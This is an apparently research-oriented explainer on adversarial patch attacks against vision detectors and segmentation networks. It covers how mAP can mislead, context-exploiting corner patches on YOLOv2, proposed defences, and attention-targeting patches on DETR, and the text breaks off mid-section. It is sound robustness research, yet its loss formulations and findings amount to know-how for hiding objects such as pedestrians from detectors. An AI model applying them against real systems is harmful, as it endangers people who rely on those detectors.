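To see what a low mAP means, it helps to follow the calculation for one class. The scoring program sorts all the detector's boxes for that class, from every test image, by confidence. It then works down the list and records precision and recall after each box. As *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes, it next fills in the dips in the curve by replacing each precision with the highest precision at that recall or any greater recall. AP is the area under the result. Pascal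 VOC 2007 estimates this area from 11 evenly spaced recall levels, which *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) writes as a sum:

$$AP=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{r\in\{0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,1\}}\ \max_{r'\ge r}\,p(r')$$

Here $p(r')$ is the precision at recall $r'$.

Suppose a test set contains ten pedestrians and the detector finds all ten with no false boxes, so AP is 100%. A patch then leaves those ten boxes unchanged but triggers ten false "person" boxes with higher scores, so the false boxes rank first.

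| Boxes read so far | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 15 | 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 100% |

The highest precision is 50%, at full recall, so the filling step raises the whole curve to 50%. AP has halved even though the detector still finds every pedestrian. In general, if the detector finds all $n$ objects but $f$ false boxes score higher than all of them, AP is $n/(n+f)$. With 90 false boxes, it would be 10%. If the false boxes had scored lower than the real ones, AP would have stayed at 100%, because the program would have reached full recall before it counted them.

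The targeted attack in *DPatch* deliberately creates false boxes of this kind. If 1,000 test images contain 60 televisions, and the detector still finds all 60 but also labels the patch "tv" with a score of 1.0 in every image, the AP for televisions is 60/1,060, or about 6%, even though none of them are hidden.

False boxes can only do limited damage to the mean, however, because each class has its own list, so a false "tv" box does not affect the AP for dogs. Ruining one class completely lowers mAP by at most 5 points on Pascal VOC, which has 20 classes, and 1.25 points on COCO, which has 80. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) gives a rough idea of how much more a general attack can do. Its background patches designed to trigger false "person" boxes lowered mAP by about 8% on eight detectors, while patches with no particular target lowered it by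 about 38%.

The "bike" patch results fit this pattern. The AP for bicycles fell to almost zero, as expected from the false bicycle boxes. But the AP for trains also fell, from 84.56% to about 40%, which false bicycle boxes cannot cause. The detector must have lost correct train boxes or ranked them below false ones. So the other 19 classes are better evidence of harm to real objects than the class the attacker targeted.

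Lee and Kolter's patch is harder to judge. Their method maximises the training loss, which false boxes of any class raise just as missed objects do. They note that the patch developed a pattern like zebra stripes. With valid colours and a threshold of 0.001, zebras had the lowest AP of any class, at 1.27%. If YOLOv3 labelled the patch as a zebra in image after image, it would produce this result without missing a single real zebra. Saha and colleagues later removed false boxes on the patch before scoring, but Lee and Kolter do not describe doing so. Still, false boxes alone could lower mean AP from 55.4% to 13.8% only if the patch triggered high-scoring boxes of most of the 80 classes. That seems unlikely for a fixed pattern, so most of the fall not explained by the patch covering objects is probably real damage to detections.

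### Hiding everything without lowering AP

AP can also stay the same when an attack succeeds. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, point out that AP depends only on the order of the boxes by score. Suppose a patch lowers the score of every real face from 0.99 to 0.3 but leaves all the background boxes at 0.1. The order and the AP do not change, but a system that acts only on boxes above 0.5 no longer finds any faces. The rows for 0.5, the live video setting, are therefore the most relevant ones in Lee and Kolter's results for measuring hiding.

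When Yang and colleagues optimised a forehead patch to stop a face detector from finding the real face, the patch also came to look like a face, whatever image they started from. The detector then reported the patch as a face. With a patch that began as random noise, precision on the easiest test images fell from 99.0% to 2.7%, and recall from 73.4% to 2.7%. A low AP would therefore combine two failures, missing real faces and reporting false ones.

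They then changed which candidate boxes the optimisation suppressed, adding those on the patch itself. The best of the new patches left precision at 98.2% and cut recall to 20.6%. This clearly shows hiding, because the detector missed most of the faces it had found before and made few false detections. But the patch touched every face, so the result does not carry over to a patch in the corner. The tables in *DPatch* and in Lee and Kolter's paper do not separate precision from recall.

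### What an AP of 9.09% reveals

The class scores in *DPatch* contain a clue that is not visible in the averages. Many of them are 9.09% or 9.10%, which is one eleventh to within rounding. These values appear for dogs, people and sofas with the targeted patch on Faster R-CNN, and for seven classes with the untargeted patch on YOLO.

The 11-point formula gives this value, 1/11 or 9.09%, when the top-ranked box is correct and the detector finds almost nothing else. In a class with more than ten objects, one correct box gives a recall below 10%. The precision at that point is 100%, so the term for recall level 0 is 1 and the other ten terms are 0. If the first correct box is ranked second, third, fourth or sixth, the result is 4.55%, 3.03%, 2.27% or 1.52%, and all of these values also appear in the results.

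Much of the apparent remaining accuracy is therefore an artefact of the scoring formula. A detector can score 9.10% by finding one person in the whole test set. For YOLO with the untargeted patch, the seven entries of 9.10% contribute about 3.2 of the remaining 3.4 points.

A detector can also score 9.09% on a class by finding fewer than 10% of its objects, provided no false box ranks above them. It can't have found 10% or more unless it ranked them below thousands of false boxes, because even a tiny precision at 10% recall would raise the score above 9.09%. So for these classes, the detector lost at least nine out of ten correct boxes or ranked them too low to be useful. With unlimited pixel values, DPatch did more than add false boxes; it damaged detection itself.

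### A missing correct box can still be a warning

Losing the correct box is different from hiding the object. In one example from *DPatch*, YOLO should have found a bicycle, but with the patch present it output a dot-sized box and the labels "sofa" and "person". The bicycle counts as missed under AP, though a driverless car might still brake for something labelled a person.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for pedestrians. It shows images where mAP falls to nearly zero although every person still has at least one box on them. In some, the detector has broken one box into several pieces, none of which overlaps the true box by the required 50%. In others, it has drawn a single box around the upper body. A car would slow down in either case. The paper proposes counting a person as hidden only if no predicted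 box touches their true box, and counting an image as successfully attacked if at least one person in it is hidden.

Switching from mAP to a stricter count of successes can reverse which of two attacks looks stronger. Cao and colleagues tested two patches on YOLOv3, both made with an earlier method, T-SEA, one using YOLOv2 and the other using YOLOv3. The first lowered mAP to 32.22% and the second to 35.07%, so by mAP the first was slightly better. By their stricter count, the first succeeded in 36.16% of images and the second in 58.36%. Both patches were on the people they were meant to hide, but if mAP can misrank them, it can also misrank patches in a corner.

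Other researchers have measured the ways a detector can fail separately. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) defines separate success rates for attacks that make objects vanish, create false objects or cause wrong labels. *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) reports a disappearance rate, the share of true objects that no box with a confidence above 0.5 overlaps sufficiently, and counts false boxes separately. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) also adds a disappearance rate to make this distinction. Researchers could compute any of these rates from the boxes that Lee and Kolter's detector produced.

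Without such a count, their tables give only a lower limit on what the detector still found. When AP is the full area under the precision-recall curve, it cannot be higher than the recall over all detections. The 23.06% AP for people at a threshold of 0.5 therefore means that YOLOv3 still drew a correct box around at least 23% of them. The true share could be 25% if there were few false boxes, or 60% if there were many.

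## Is it context that the patch exploits?

Saha and colleagues designed their experiment so that a lower score could not be explained by covered objects or by false boxes on the patch. They attacked YOLOv2 on Pascal VOC photographs resized to 416 × 416 pixels, with a 100 × 100 pixel patch at the top left that fills 5.8% of the image. For each class, they kept only the images in which no object of that class overlaps the patch. Before scoring, they deleted any false boxes the detector drew on the patch, so the score mainly reflects the patch's effect on the rest of the image. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022), a later paper on patch attacks, credits them with introducing this step.

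Their attack also has a narrower aim than Lee and Kolter's, which raises the whole training loss. It lowers the probability of one class that the attacker picks, such as "aeroplane". Creating false aeroplanes doesn't serve this aim, so a fall in the AP for aeroplanes mostly reflects real aeroplanes that the detector missed or ranked too low. Each class has its own patches, so the mAP under attack is an average over 20 separate attacks and doesn't measure the damage a single patch does to every class.

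Patches optimised separately for each photograph lowered mAP from 76.04% to 55.42%, and universal patches lowered it from 76.85% to 56.24%. White squares, random noise and pasted objects in the same place left mAP near 76%, so the loss of about 20 points comes from the optimisation. The two kinds of patch did equally well, which is odd because a patch fitted to one photograph should beat a pattern that has to work on all of them. The per-image patches got at most 250 steps each, so they probably stopped short of the best solution, and more steps might lower mAP further.

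The effect was larger on KITTI, a set of street photographs taken from a moving car. AP fell from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people. The drop for cars was 46% of the clean score, compared with 22% to 24% on Pascal VOC.

### Some classes barely suffer

Individual classes vary widely around these averages. The table shows how many points of AP eight classes lost under three versions of the attack. In the last column, the patch lowers the objectness score instead of the probability of one class.

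| Class | Universal patch | Per-image patch | Per-image patch against objectness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 49.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 |
| Train | 45.5 | 35.3 | 25.1 |
| Bird | 37.5 | 31.1 | 25.8 |
| Cat | 36.2 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| Person | 10.2 | 15.8 | 17.3 |
| Bottle | 5.0 | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| Sofa | 4.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Dining table | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.1 |

Context does not seem to explain which classes the universal attack affects most. Aeroplanes, trains and birds tend to appear in front of sky or beside tracks, so disrupting the detector's use of context could make them harder to detect. The AP for aeroplanes did fall from 79.25% to 29.66%. But dining tables usually stand among chairs and plates, which should also be helpful context, and their AP only went from 77.39% to 77.12%. Cats turn up almost anywhere, yet their AP fell by 36 points.

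Bottles also fit the context explanation poorly. Kayhan and van Gemert found that Faster R-CNN lost 61% on bottles, one of its most context-dependent classes, when they removed the surroundings. In YOLOv2, the corner patch lowered AP on bottles by only 5 to 11 points, from a clean AP of about 50%. The two experiments used different detectors and photographs, so the comparison is loose. Another possible explanation is that detecting a bottle depends on what is right next to it, such as a table top or a hand, which a patch in the corner does not cover.

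Much of the vulnerability seems to have little to do with class, with cats as the main exception. In the objectness column, a patch that only lowers the probability of "any object" brought mAP down to 58.49%, almost as far as the class-specific patches did. Aeroplanes again lost the most and dining tables the least.

Saha and colleagues also tried to relabel objects instead of hiding them. They replaced the true labels of all objects with a target class and optimised the patch so that the detector would predict that class. The score against these false labels rose from about zero to 18.61% on average, and to 28.64% when the target was "person". So the patch can sometimes change the reported class of an object it does not touch, though less reliably than it can hide the object.

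### The effect grows much faster than the patch

Their supplementary results repeat the attack with smaller patches on the same images.

| Patch side (pixels) | Share of image | mAP, per-image patch | mAP, universal patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0% | 76.04 | 76.85 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 73.77 | 76.47 |
| 75 | 3.3% | 66.79 | 72.25 |
| 100 | 5.8% | 55.42 | 56.24 |

Enlarging the universal patch from 50 to 100 pixels quadruples its area but increases its damage more than fiftyfold, from 0.4 points to 20.6. Part of the reason may be that a larger patch in the corner also reaches closer to the objects. *CBA* (2023), which attacks detectors in aerial photographs, also concludes from earlier work that attacks get stronger as the patch gets bigger or closer to the target.

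### Two things that "context" can mean

Saha and colleagues attribute all this to spatial context. The experiment shows that pixels outside an object affect its detection, but this could happen in two ways.

One possibility is that the patch exploits what the detector has learned about scenes. Training photographs show aeroplanes mostly against sky or runway, so the network may have learned to raise the aeroplane score near sky. A patch whose features resemble a kitchen's would then lower the score by giving misleading evidence about the scene. If this explanation is right, a network that had learned no associations between objects and scenes would be immune.

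The other possible explanation is that the patch produces a strong signal with no meaning. The wide filters that carry information about the sky to a distant cell also carry information about whatever else is in the corner. If the patch's pixels produce large enough numbers inside the network, they can shift a distant score even though those numbers don't correspond to any scene the network ever saw. If this explanation is right, a detector could be vulnerable without having learned anything about where aeroplanes usually appear.

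There is direct evidence that patches produce such signals, though in image classifiers rather than detectors. In *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked the classifier ResNet-50 with patches covering 5% of the image. At each position, a layer of the network holds a list of numbers called a feature vector, whose overall size is its norm. Yu and colleagues divided the change at the patch's position by the average norm for the unpatched image. This ratio rose from 1.05 early in the network to 3.39 in the last layer. The change faded with distance from the patch along a bell curve, as the theory of effective receptive fields predicts.

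A classifier like ResNet-50 averages over all positions before it decides, so one very large vector at any position can determine the answer. YOLOv2 does not average this way. The patch's disturbance has to reach each grid cell through the filters, and it fades with distance, so objects far from the patch should be safe from it. The classifier result therefore makes the signal explanation plausible for detectors, especially at short range, but does not establish it.

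Rosenfeld and colleagues leaned the same way in 2018, about a year before Saha and colleagues' paper. They considered contextual reasoning as an explanation for the effects of their pasted elephants and concluded that its apparent effects are probably special cases of feature interference. In a side experiment, they uploaded a photograph with a pasted keyboard to Google's image-analysis service, which also reads text. The service read a distant sign as "dog bi" with the keyboard in one place and as "La Cop" with the keyboard in another. This is hard to explain by knowledge of scenes, since a keyboard's position seems to imply nothing about the words on a sign. But it was one preliminary example on a system whose workings are not public.

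### Changing the detector instead of the patch

The controls with white squares and noise vary what is in the corner. Saha and colleagues also varied the detector, limiting its use of the surroundings in three ways. If the patch depends on context, these limits should make it less effective. The table gives mAP in per cent, with the per-image attack on the standard detector for comparison.

| Detector | No patch | With patch | Points lost |
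|---|---|---|---|
| Standard YOLOv2 | 76.04 | 55.42 | 20.6 |
| Late filters reduced to 1 × 1 | 59.55 | 59.57 | 0 |
| Penalty on gradients outside the box | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |
| Trained on out-of-context pastes | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |

**Smaller filters.** A 1 × 1 filter covers a single position, so it cannot pass information between positions. With such filters in the late layers, the patch had no effect. The late layers matter so much because they contribute most of the receptive field. YOLOv2 has six 3 × 3 layers at an accumulated stride of 32, and each adds 64 pixels, which makes 384 of the total 566. If all six became 1 × 1 layers, each output would depend on a region only 182 pixels wide, or 91 in each direction.

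This result is the most convincing evidence that the effect travels through wide filters. It doesn't show whether those filters carry scene knowledge or meaningless signals, because the change blocks both. The change also lowered clean accuracy by more than 16 points, but that drop doesn't measure the value of context, because the detector also lost part of its view of the objects themselves. With a 182-pixel field, no single output can cover the whole of a train that fills the picture. A 1 × 1 filter also has a ninth as many weights as a 3 × 3 one.

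**The gradient penalty.** The second method keeps the wide filters but trains the network not to rely on distant input. In simplified form, it minimises

$$L = L_{\text{detection}} + \lambda \sum_{p\,\notin\,\text{box}} \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_p}\right|$$

Here $L_{\text{detection}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $s$ is the score for an object, and $a_p$ is a value the network computes at position $p$. The sum runs only over positions outside the object's box, so training penalizes the network whenever its score for an aeroplane is sensitive to anything outside the aeroplane's box. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

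This was the best result of the three. Clean accuracy did not fall, so YOLOv2 may not need much of the distant context it normally uses, at least on Pascal VOC. The patch's damage shrank by almost half. The remaining 11 points of damage are no surprise, because a network can be insensitive to small changes in normal images and still react strongly to abnormal ones.

**Out-of-context training.** In the third method, Saha and colleagues trained the detector on objects pasted into scenes where they do not belong. The patch then lowered the detector's score by 5.3 points, about a quarter of the original drop. This is the strongest evidence that the patch exploits scene knowledge, since the filters and their reach stayed the same and only the relation between objects and their surroundings changed. Training on aeroplanes in kitchens does not teach a network to associate aeroplanes with sky, so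 the patch has less to exploit.

This result also fits the signal reading. When the surroundings never help, training pushes the network to ignore everything outside the object, whether it is sky or an arbitrary pattern, and weaker connections carry any signal less well. If the pasting really removed the link between objects and scenes, the 5.3 points that remain cannot come from scene knowledge. This training also lowered clean accuracy by more than 10 points, so the resulting detector would be a poor replacement for the original.

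### Finding or blurring the patch

Two other defences in the same paper target the patch itself and leave the detector's use of context unchanged. One is a separate network that looks for adversarial patches. It scored 98.27% on ordinary patches but only 5.54% on patches also optimised to evade it. The other is blurring, which smooths out the fine pixel patterns that optimised patches tend to have. With blurring, mAP was 71.53%, but it fell to 53.25%, slightly worse than with no defence, when the attacker allowed for the blur while computing the patch.

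Blurring and the patch-finding network both failed because the attacker can include them in the optimisation loop, and the gradient then leads to patterns that survive them. The three changes to the detector are harder to get around, and the 1 × 1 filters are impossible to get around for any output whose receptive field doesn't contain the patch. The gradient penalty and the out-of-context training have no such guarantee. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on provable defences, makes this objection to out-of-context training and adds that both the attack and the defence target only YOLOv2, so it is unclear whether they carry over to other detectors.

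### Newer detectors

Later studies test parts of the claim on other detectors, but they change the protocol in important ways. *Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) has the closest set-up, using YOLOv3 on COCO with the same patch and image sizes as Saha and colleagues. Its patches could overlap objects, so Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared the number of boxes the detector produced with the patch and with a plain white square in the same place. A success rate of 95% means that, on average, the detector produced 95% fewer boxes with the patch than with the white square.

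A patch that stayed in the centre of the image during both training and testing reached 95% success. Moving it by a single pixel cut success to about 18%. A one-pixel shift does not change the scene that a patch suggests, so a patch that worked by suggesting the wrong scene should have kept working. The patch must instead have relied on how its pixels lined up with the positions that the network's strided layers sample.

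The result applies less clearly to patches trained for many positions. Success was 72.1% with random placement during training, and 73.5% when the position also varied from image to image within a training step. These patches still worked when moved and had more elaborate visual patterns, so they may contain scene-like content. Saha and colleagues kept their patch in one place, as in the fragile version. Their published figures don't show whether it would have worked after being moved, but the test would be easy to run.

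Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, got a very different result with S3FD, a detector built to find even tiny faces. They trained patches with the methods of DPatch and of Lee and Kolter and pasted them at random places in indoor photographs of walking people. Of the 3,000 faces that S3FD found without a patch, it still found 2,977 with the DPatch patch and 2,967 with the Lee and Kolter patch. The Lee and Kolter patch still lowered AP to about 4%, because it caused 38,235 false detections.

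To see where the few missed faces were, they shifted each of ten photographs in steps of 25 pixels, producing 24,654 images with faces spread over the whole frame. With the patch fixed in the corner, the missed faces clustered around it. Okano and colleagues argue that detecting small faces relies on small areas of the image, so only a nearby patch can interfere. That fits the 1 × 1 filter result, in which a narrow view protected the detector. It doesn't distinguish between the two readings, though, because a narrow view limits scene knowledge and signals equally.

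They then tiled the patch over the entire background behind the person. S3FD still found 1,967 of the 3,000 faces, and 3,227 of 3,315 in a second dataset of mostly large faces. One reason may be that a face looks much the same wherever it is, so the surroundings add little information.

For modern general-purpose detectors, the best evidence on scene knowledge comes from *ContextShift*, which uses no optimised patches. It tests five detectors, including YOLO26, Faster R-CNN and three transformer-based models. Cutting out a single object and placing it in a natural scene with no other detectable objects raised missed detections by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. Often the detector produced no box in the right place at any confidence, so lowering the threshold would have recovered only some of the missed objects.

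Replacing the background with an artificial one helps to separate the two readings. Missed detections rose by 13.3% on average over the five detectors on a plain colour, and by 32.4% on smooth random noise. Neither background contains a scene, so the first figure roughly measures the harm from losing context, and the difference between the figures roughly measures the additional harm from a meaningless pattern. By this estimate, interference did more harm than the absence of useful context. The estimate is crude, partly because a plain background makes an object's outline easier to see, which should offset some of the loss.

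*ContextShift* also found that a better match between object and scene did not always help. The detectors did best when an object appeared in a type of scene about as often as chance would predict, and worse when the pairing was much rarer or more common. In unedited COCO photographs, they missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical scenes than in the middle group, and 8% to 23% more in the most typical ones. The paper attributes the drop in typical scenes to detectors learning narrow patterns of lighting, scale and layout for familiar pairings, then doing worse on objects that only partly match them. Typical scenes may also be more cluttered, and therefore harder.

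*ContextShift* suggests that out-of-context training may not have to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. It retrained YOLO on the normal COCO photographs plus about 9% edited ones, with objects moved, resized, rotated or placed in new scenes. Average precision on unedited images improved by 1.1% to 2.6%, whereas Saha and colleagues' version lost more than 10 points. Missed detections fell by 8.9% to 21.1%. This milder training might also make detectors more robust to corner patches with little loss of accuracy, but *ContextShift* does not test it against an attacker.

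### How to tell the two readings apart

Most of the results so far fit both explanations, and the rest are split between them. The out-of-context training favours scene knowledge. The one-pixel shift, the pasted objects that had no effect and the effect of random noise favour a meaningless signal. The universal patches fit both, because a pattern that works in every photograph might be a general "not outdoors" cue or a disturbance unrelated to the photograph.

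A better experiment would let the attacker put only unedited crops from real photographs in the corner, and search a million of them for the 100 × 100 crop that hides the most aeroplanes. Such crops carry scene information but are unlikely to produce the extreme features of an optimised pattern. If the best crop lowers the detector's score by 15 points, scene knowledge explains most of the effect that Saha and colleagues found, and if it lowers the score by one point, scene knowledge explains very little of it. Their pasted-object control lowered the score by only about a tenth of a point, but they did not choose the objects for the damage they would do.

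The opposite test removes the scene knowledge. One could train YOLOv2 from scratch on images where every object sits on a randomly chosen background, check that its accuracy no longer depends on the background, and then optimise a corner patch against it. If objects still disappeared, the signal would have to be the cause. It would be important to record the distance from the patch to each missed object, since the signal should fade with distance, whereas a change in how the detector interprets the whole scene could affect every aeroplane in the picture.

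## Do networks built to gather more context suffer more?

Saha and colleagues protected YOLOv2 from their corner patch by narrowing its late filters. If the patch works because the network uses information from distant parts of the image, networks that gather more of that information should be more vulnerable. Testing this requires several networks that differ mainly in how they gather information, all under the same attack. The clearest such comparisons come from segmentation networks, where an attacker can change pixels on the road and count how many of a car's pixels change label.

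### Altering the road to relabel the cars

*Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) compared five networks on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken from a car. FCN has no special means of gathering context. PSPNet, PSANet and DANet add a context module to the same ResNet that FCN uses. PSPNet's module averages features over large blocks of the image, PSANet's connects each position to every other position, and DANet's uses attention. DRN has no such module, but its convolutions skip over pixels and so cover a wider area.

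The attacker could change only pixels of static things, such as road and buildings, and tried to make the network label vehicles and other moving objects as the nearest background class, for example a car as road. The changes were faint noise computed separately for each image, rather than a patch of freely chosen colours. Nakka and Salzmann then kept the noise a minimum distance away from every moving object, in images of 512 × 1024 pixels. The table shows the share of pixels on moving objects that the network labelled as the attacker intended.

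| Network | Context from | 0 pixels away | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Ordinary convolutions | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Wider convolutions | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | Attention | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Averaging over blocks | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Links between all positions | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

The attack stopped once it had relabelled 90% of the target pixels, so 90% is a ceiling. A gap of 50 pixels protected FCN almost completely, while the three networks with context modules were still badly affected at 100 pixels. Success fell with distance in every network, even in PSANet, which connects all positions directly. Part of that fall may be because a wider gap leaves the attacker fewer pixels to change.

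How far a network reaches for context fits the results better than its accuracy does. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to these attacks, but their own accuracy figures support this only in part. PSPNet and PSANet have the best clean scores, at 0.73 and 0.72 against 0.66 for FCN. But DANet scores only 0.67 and DRN 0.64, and both are easier to attack than FCN.

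They also trained a universal version of the noise, confined to one rectangle at the centre of every image, using 100 photographs for training and 400 for testing. With the rectangle covering 9% of the image, the share of pixels that changed label was 18% for FCN, 28% for DRN, 42% for DANet, 83% for PSPNet and 90% for PSANet. These shares include the pixels under the rectangle, which could make up half of FCN's figure. PSPNet, which only averages, did much worse than DANet, which uses attention, so gathering context without attention can also be risky.

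### Adding attention and taking it away

*Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a patch of 150 × 150 pixels in the lower right corner of the image. The attacker tried to make the network output false labels for the whole image. In one version, the false labels replace every class in the photograph with a class that does not appear in it, so the outlines stay correct but every label is wrong. The score is the overlap between the network's output and the false labels, so a high score means the attack succeeded.

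| Network | Attention | Overlap with the attacker's labels |
|---|---|---|
| UPerNet on ConvNeXt | None | 5.9% |
| FCN on ResNet-101 | None | 7.0% |
| FPN on PoolFormer | None, pooling instead | 9.6% |
| UPerNet on Swin | Within local windows | 20.8% |
| Non-local network on ResNet-50 | Global, added to convolutions | 40.4% |
| Segmenter on ViT | Global | 74.6% |
| UPerNet on DeiT | Global | 79.2% |

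The three UPerNet rows share the part of the network that turns features into labels, and the attacker's score rises from 5.9% to 79.2% as attention goes from absent to global. Two other rows help rule out the idea that transformers are vulnerable for a reason unrelated to attention. PoolFormer, which is built like a vision transformer but uses pooling in place of attention, resisted the attack well. The non-local network, a convolutional ResNet with global attention added, did not resist it well.

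Yuan and colleagues also capped attention in SegFormer, another network with global attention, so that no position could give more than 30% of its attention to any one other position. The attacker's score fell from 49.3% to 34.1%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. So large attention weights account for some of the attack's effect. The rest may remain because a patch this wide covers many positions, and the cap does not limit the total attention given to them.

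Moving the patch mattered much less for SegFormer than for the convolutional networks. The attacker's score on the unmodified model was between 46.6% and 49.3% with the patch in each of the four corners, and 52.4% with it in the centre.

Even without an attacker, global attention mixes distant parts of an image. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) finds that vision transformers tend to spread information about the main object into positions that show only background. Restricting attention to local windows reduced this but slightly lowered classification accuracy.

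### How one position can take nearly all the attention

An attention layer works on tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe one position in the image. From every token it computes three new lists, called a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the layer compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token and turns the results into weights:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j$$

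Here $d$ is the length of the lists and $v_j$ is the value of token $j$. The fraction is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to one. Nothing in the formula makes the weights shrink with distance, though a network can learn to favour nearby tokens.

The exponential makes attention weights very sensitive to differences in score. Suppose there are 625 tokens and a query matches all of their keys equally well, so each gets a weight of 0.16%. If the score of one key rises by 5, its weight becomes 19%. If the score rises by 11, its weight becomes 99%, and the query receives almost nothing from the rest of the image.

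To hide everything, a patch would have to win this competition for nearly every query at once. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* how one key can do that. In trained networks, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, with a gap between them, so moving one key toward the queries brings it closer to all of them. If the two groups were mixed, the same move would take the key farther from some queries. Training also makes the comparison more sensitive. In the encoder of DETR, a transformer detector, the largest factor by which the query and key matrices can amplify a change rises from about 1.3 before training to between 8 and 50 afterwards, depending on the layer.

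Ordinary attacks make little use of this weakness because of how gradients pass through the softmax. If a token has weight $w$, a small rise in its score changes the weight at a rate of $w(1-w)$. For a token with a weight of one in a million, that rate is also about one in a million, so the gradient is close to zero even though raising the score by 18 would lift the weight above 98%. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part of the gradient that passes through the weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values. An ordinary attack therefore mainly changes the content that the patch contributes, rather than the weights.

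Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a second loss that skips the softmax. It is the average score between all $n$ queries and the patch's key, $k_p$:

$$L_{\text{attention}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{q_j\cdot k_p}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The gradient of this loss does not vanish when the weight is tiny, so the optimisation can keep raising the score until the weight starts to change.

### A small patch near the corner of DETR's input

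DETR first runs a ResNet, treats each position in the resulting feature map as a token, and passes the tokens through attention layers called the encoder. A second set of layers, the decoder, starts from a fixed list of learned queries. For each query, the decoder gathers information from the encoder's output and then predicts either an object with its box or "background".

Lovisotto and colleagues enlarged each image so that its shorter side was 800 pixels, then placed a patch centred 80 pixels from the top and left edges. They optimised the patch to make DETR report only background, which produces missed detections rather than false boxes. They ignored predicted and true boxes with more than half their area under the patch. The patch could still overlap a large object, but at this size it would hide little of it. The table gives mAP on 100 COCO images. The "fine map" models have a feature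 map with twice the resolution and so at least 2,500 tokens, against at least 625 for the others.

| Patch and loss | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, fine map | ResNet-101 | ResNet-101, fine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 53.00 | 54.25 | 54.41 | 56.74 |
| 48 pixels, ordinary loss | 42.08 | 27.69 | 37.89 | 41.32 |
| 48 pixels, attention loss added | 34.88 | 18.94 | 9.80 | 17.05 |
| 56 pixels, ordinary loss | 37.74 | 24.13 | 32.06 | 38.28 |
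| 56 pixels, attention loss added | 28.19 | 14.68 | 3.30 | 6.82 |
| 64 pixels, ordinary loss | 34.91 | 17.67 | 31.76 | 34.71 |
| 64 pixels, attention loss added | 21.03 | 7.34 | 2.07 | 4.19 |
| 64 pixels, attention loss only | 29.52 | 15.03 | 2.05 | 10.18 |

The largest patch covers less than 0.64% of the image, about a ninth of the share that Saha and colleagues needed to lower YOLOv2's score by 20 points. With the attention loss added, this patch caused DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone to make almost no correct detections.

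The optimisation in the bottom row used no information about objects or classes. It only drew the queries of the first encoder layer toward one token, yet mAP on the ResNet-101 model fell to 2.05%. This favours the signal reading over the scene-knowledge reading, at least for DETR, because nothing in that loss rewards a patch for resembling a misleading scene. The attention-only patch beat the ordinary one in nine of the twelve combinations of patch size and model. The three exceptions were all ResNet-50 models with the smaller patches.

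Lovisotto and colleagues also traced the damage to one token. The ResNet spreads the patch's influence over many tokens before the encoder starts, so the patch could have worked through any of them. They computed the target token's key from the clean image and replaced the attacked key with it. For the 64-pixel patch made with both losses, this restored mAP to between 48.85% and 56.61%. For patches made with the ordinary loss alone, mAP stayed between 17.51% and 38.96%, so those patches harm DETR in a different way.

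It is less clear why ResNet-101 models suffer so much more. ResNet-101 has a much wider receptive field than ResNet-50, but that can't be the main reason, since the ordinary 64-pixel patch did similar damage to both (31.76% and 34.91%). Lovisotto and colleagues note only that the larger models are more vulnerable to the attention loss.

The patch's position was varied for image classifiers, with a 16-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, but not for DETR. The convolutional ResNet-50 classified 49.0% of images correctly with the patch in the corner and 31.1% with it in the centre. The transformer ViT-B classified 0.1% and 0.2% correctly. Its similar accuracy at both positions matches the SegFormer result and differs from the steep decline with distance in FCN.

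These attacks are all white-box, with a separate patch for each image, placed exactly where it lines up with the target token. The 100 images also seem easier than average, since the same kind of ResNet-50 model scores 42.1% on the full COCO validation set of 5,000. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, object that nobody checked whether these patches transfer to other models, and that patches in general are easy to see and depend heavily on location. They also say, mistakenly, that the study lacks validation on DETR variants, but the table covers four.

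### When each query reads only a few points

Comparing every query with every key is slow when there are many tokens. Deformable DETR, a later design, avoids it by letting each query read the feature map at only a few points, for example four:

$$\text{output}_q=\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{qk}\;x(p_q+\Delta p_{qk})$$

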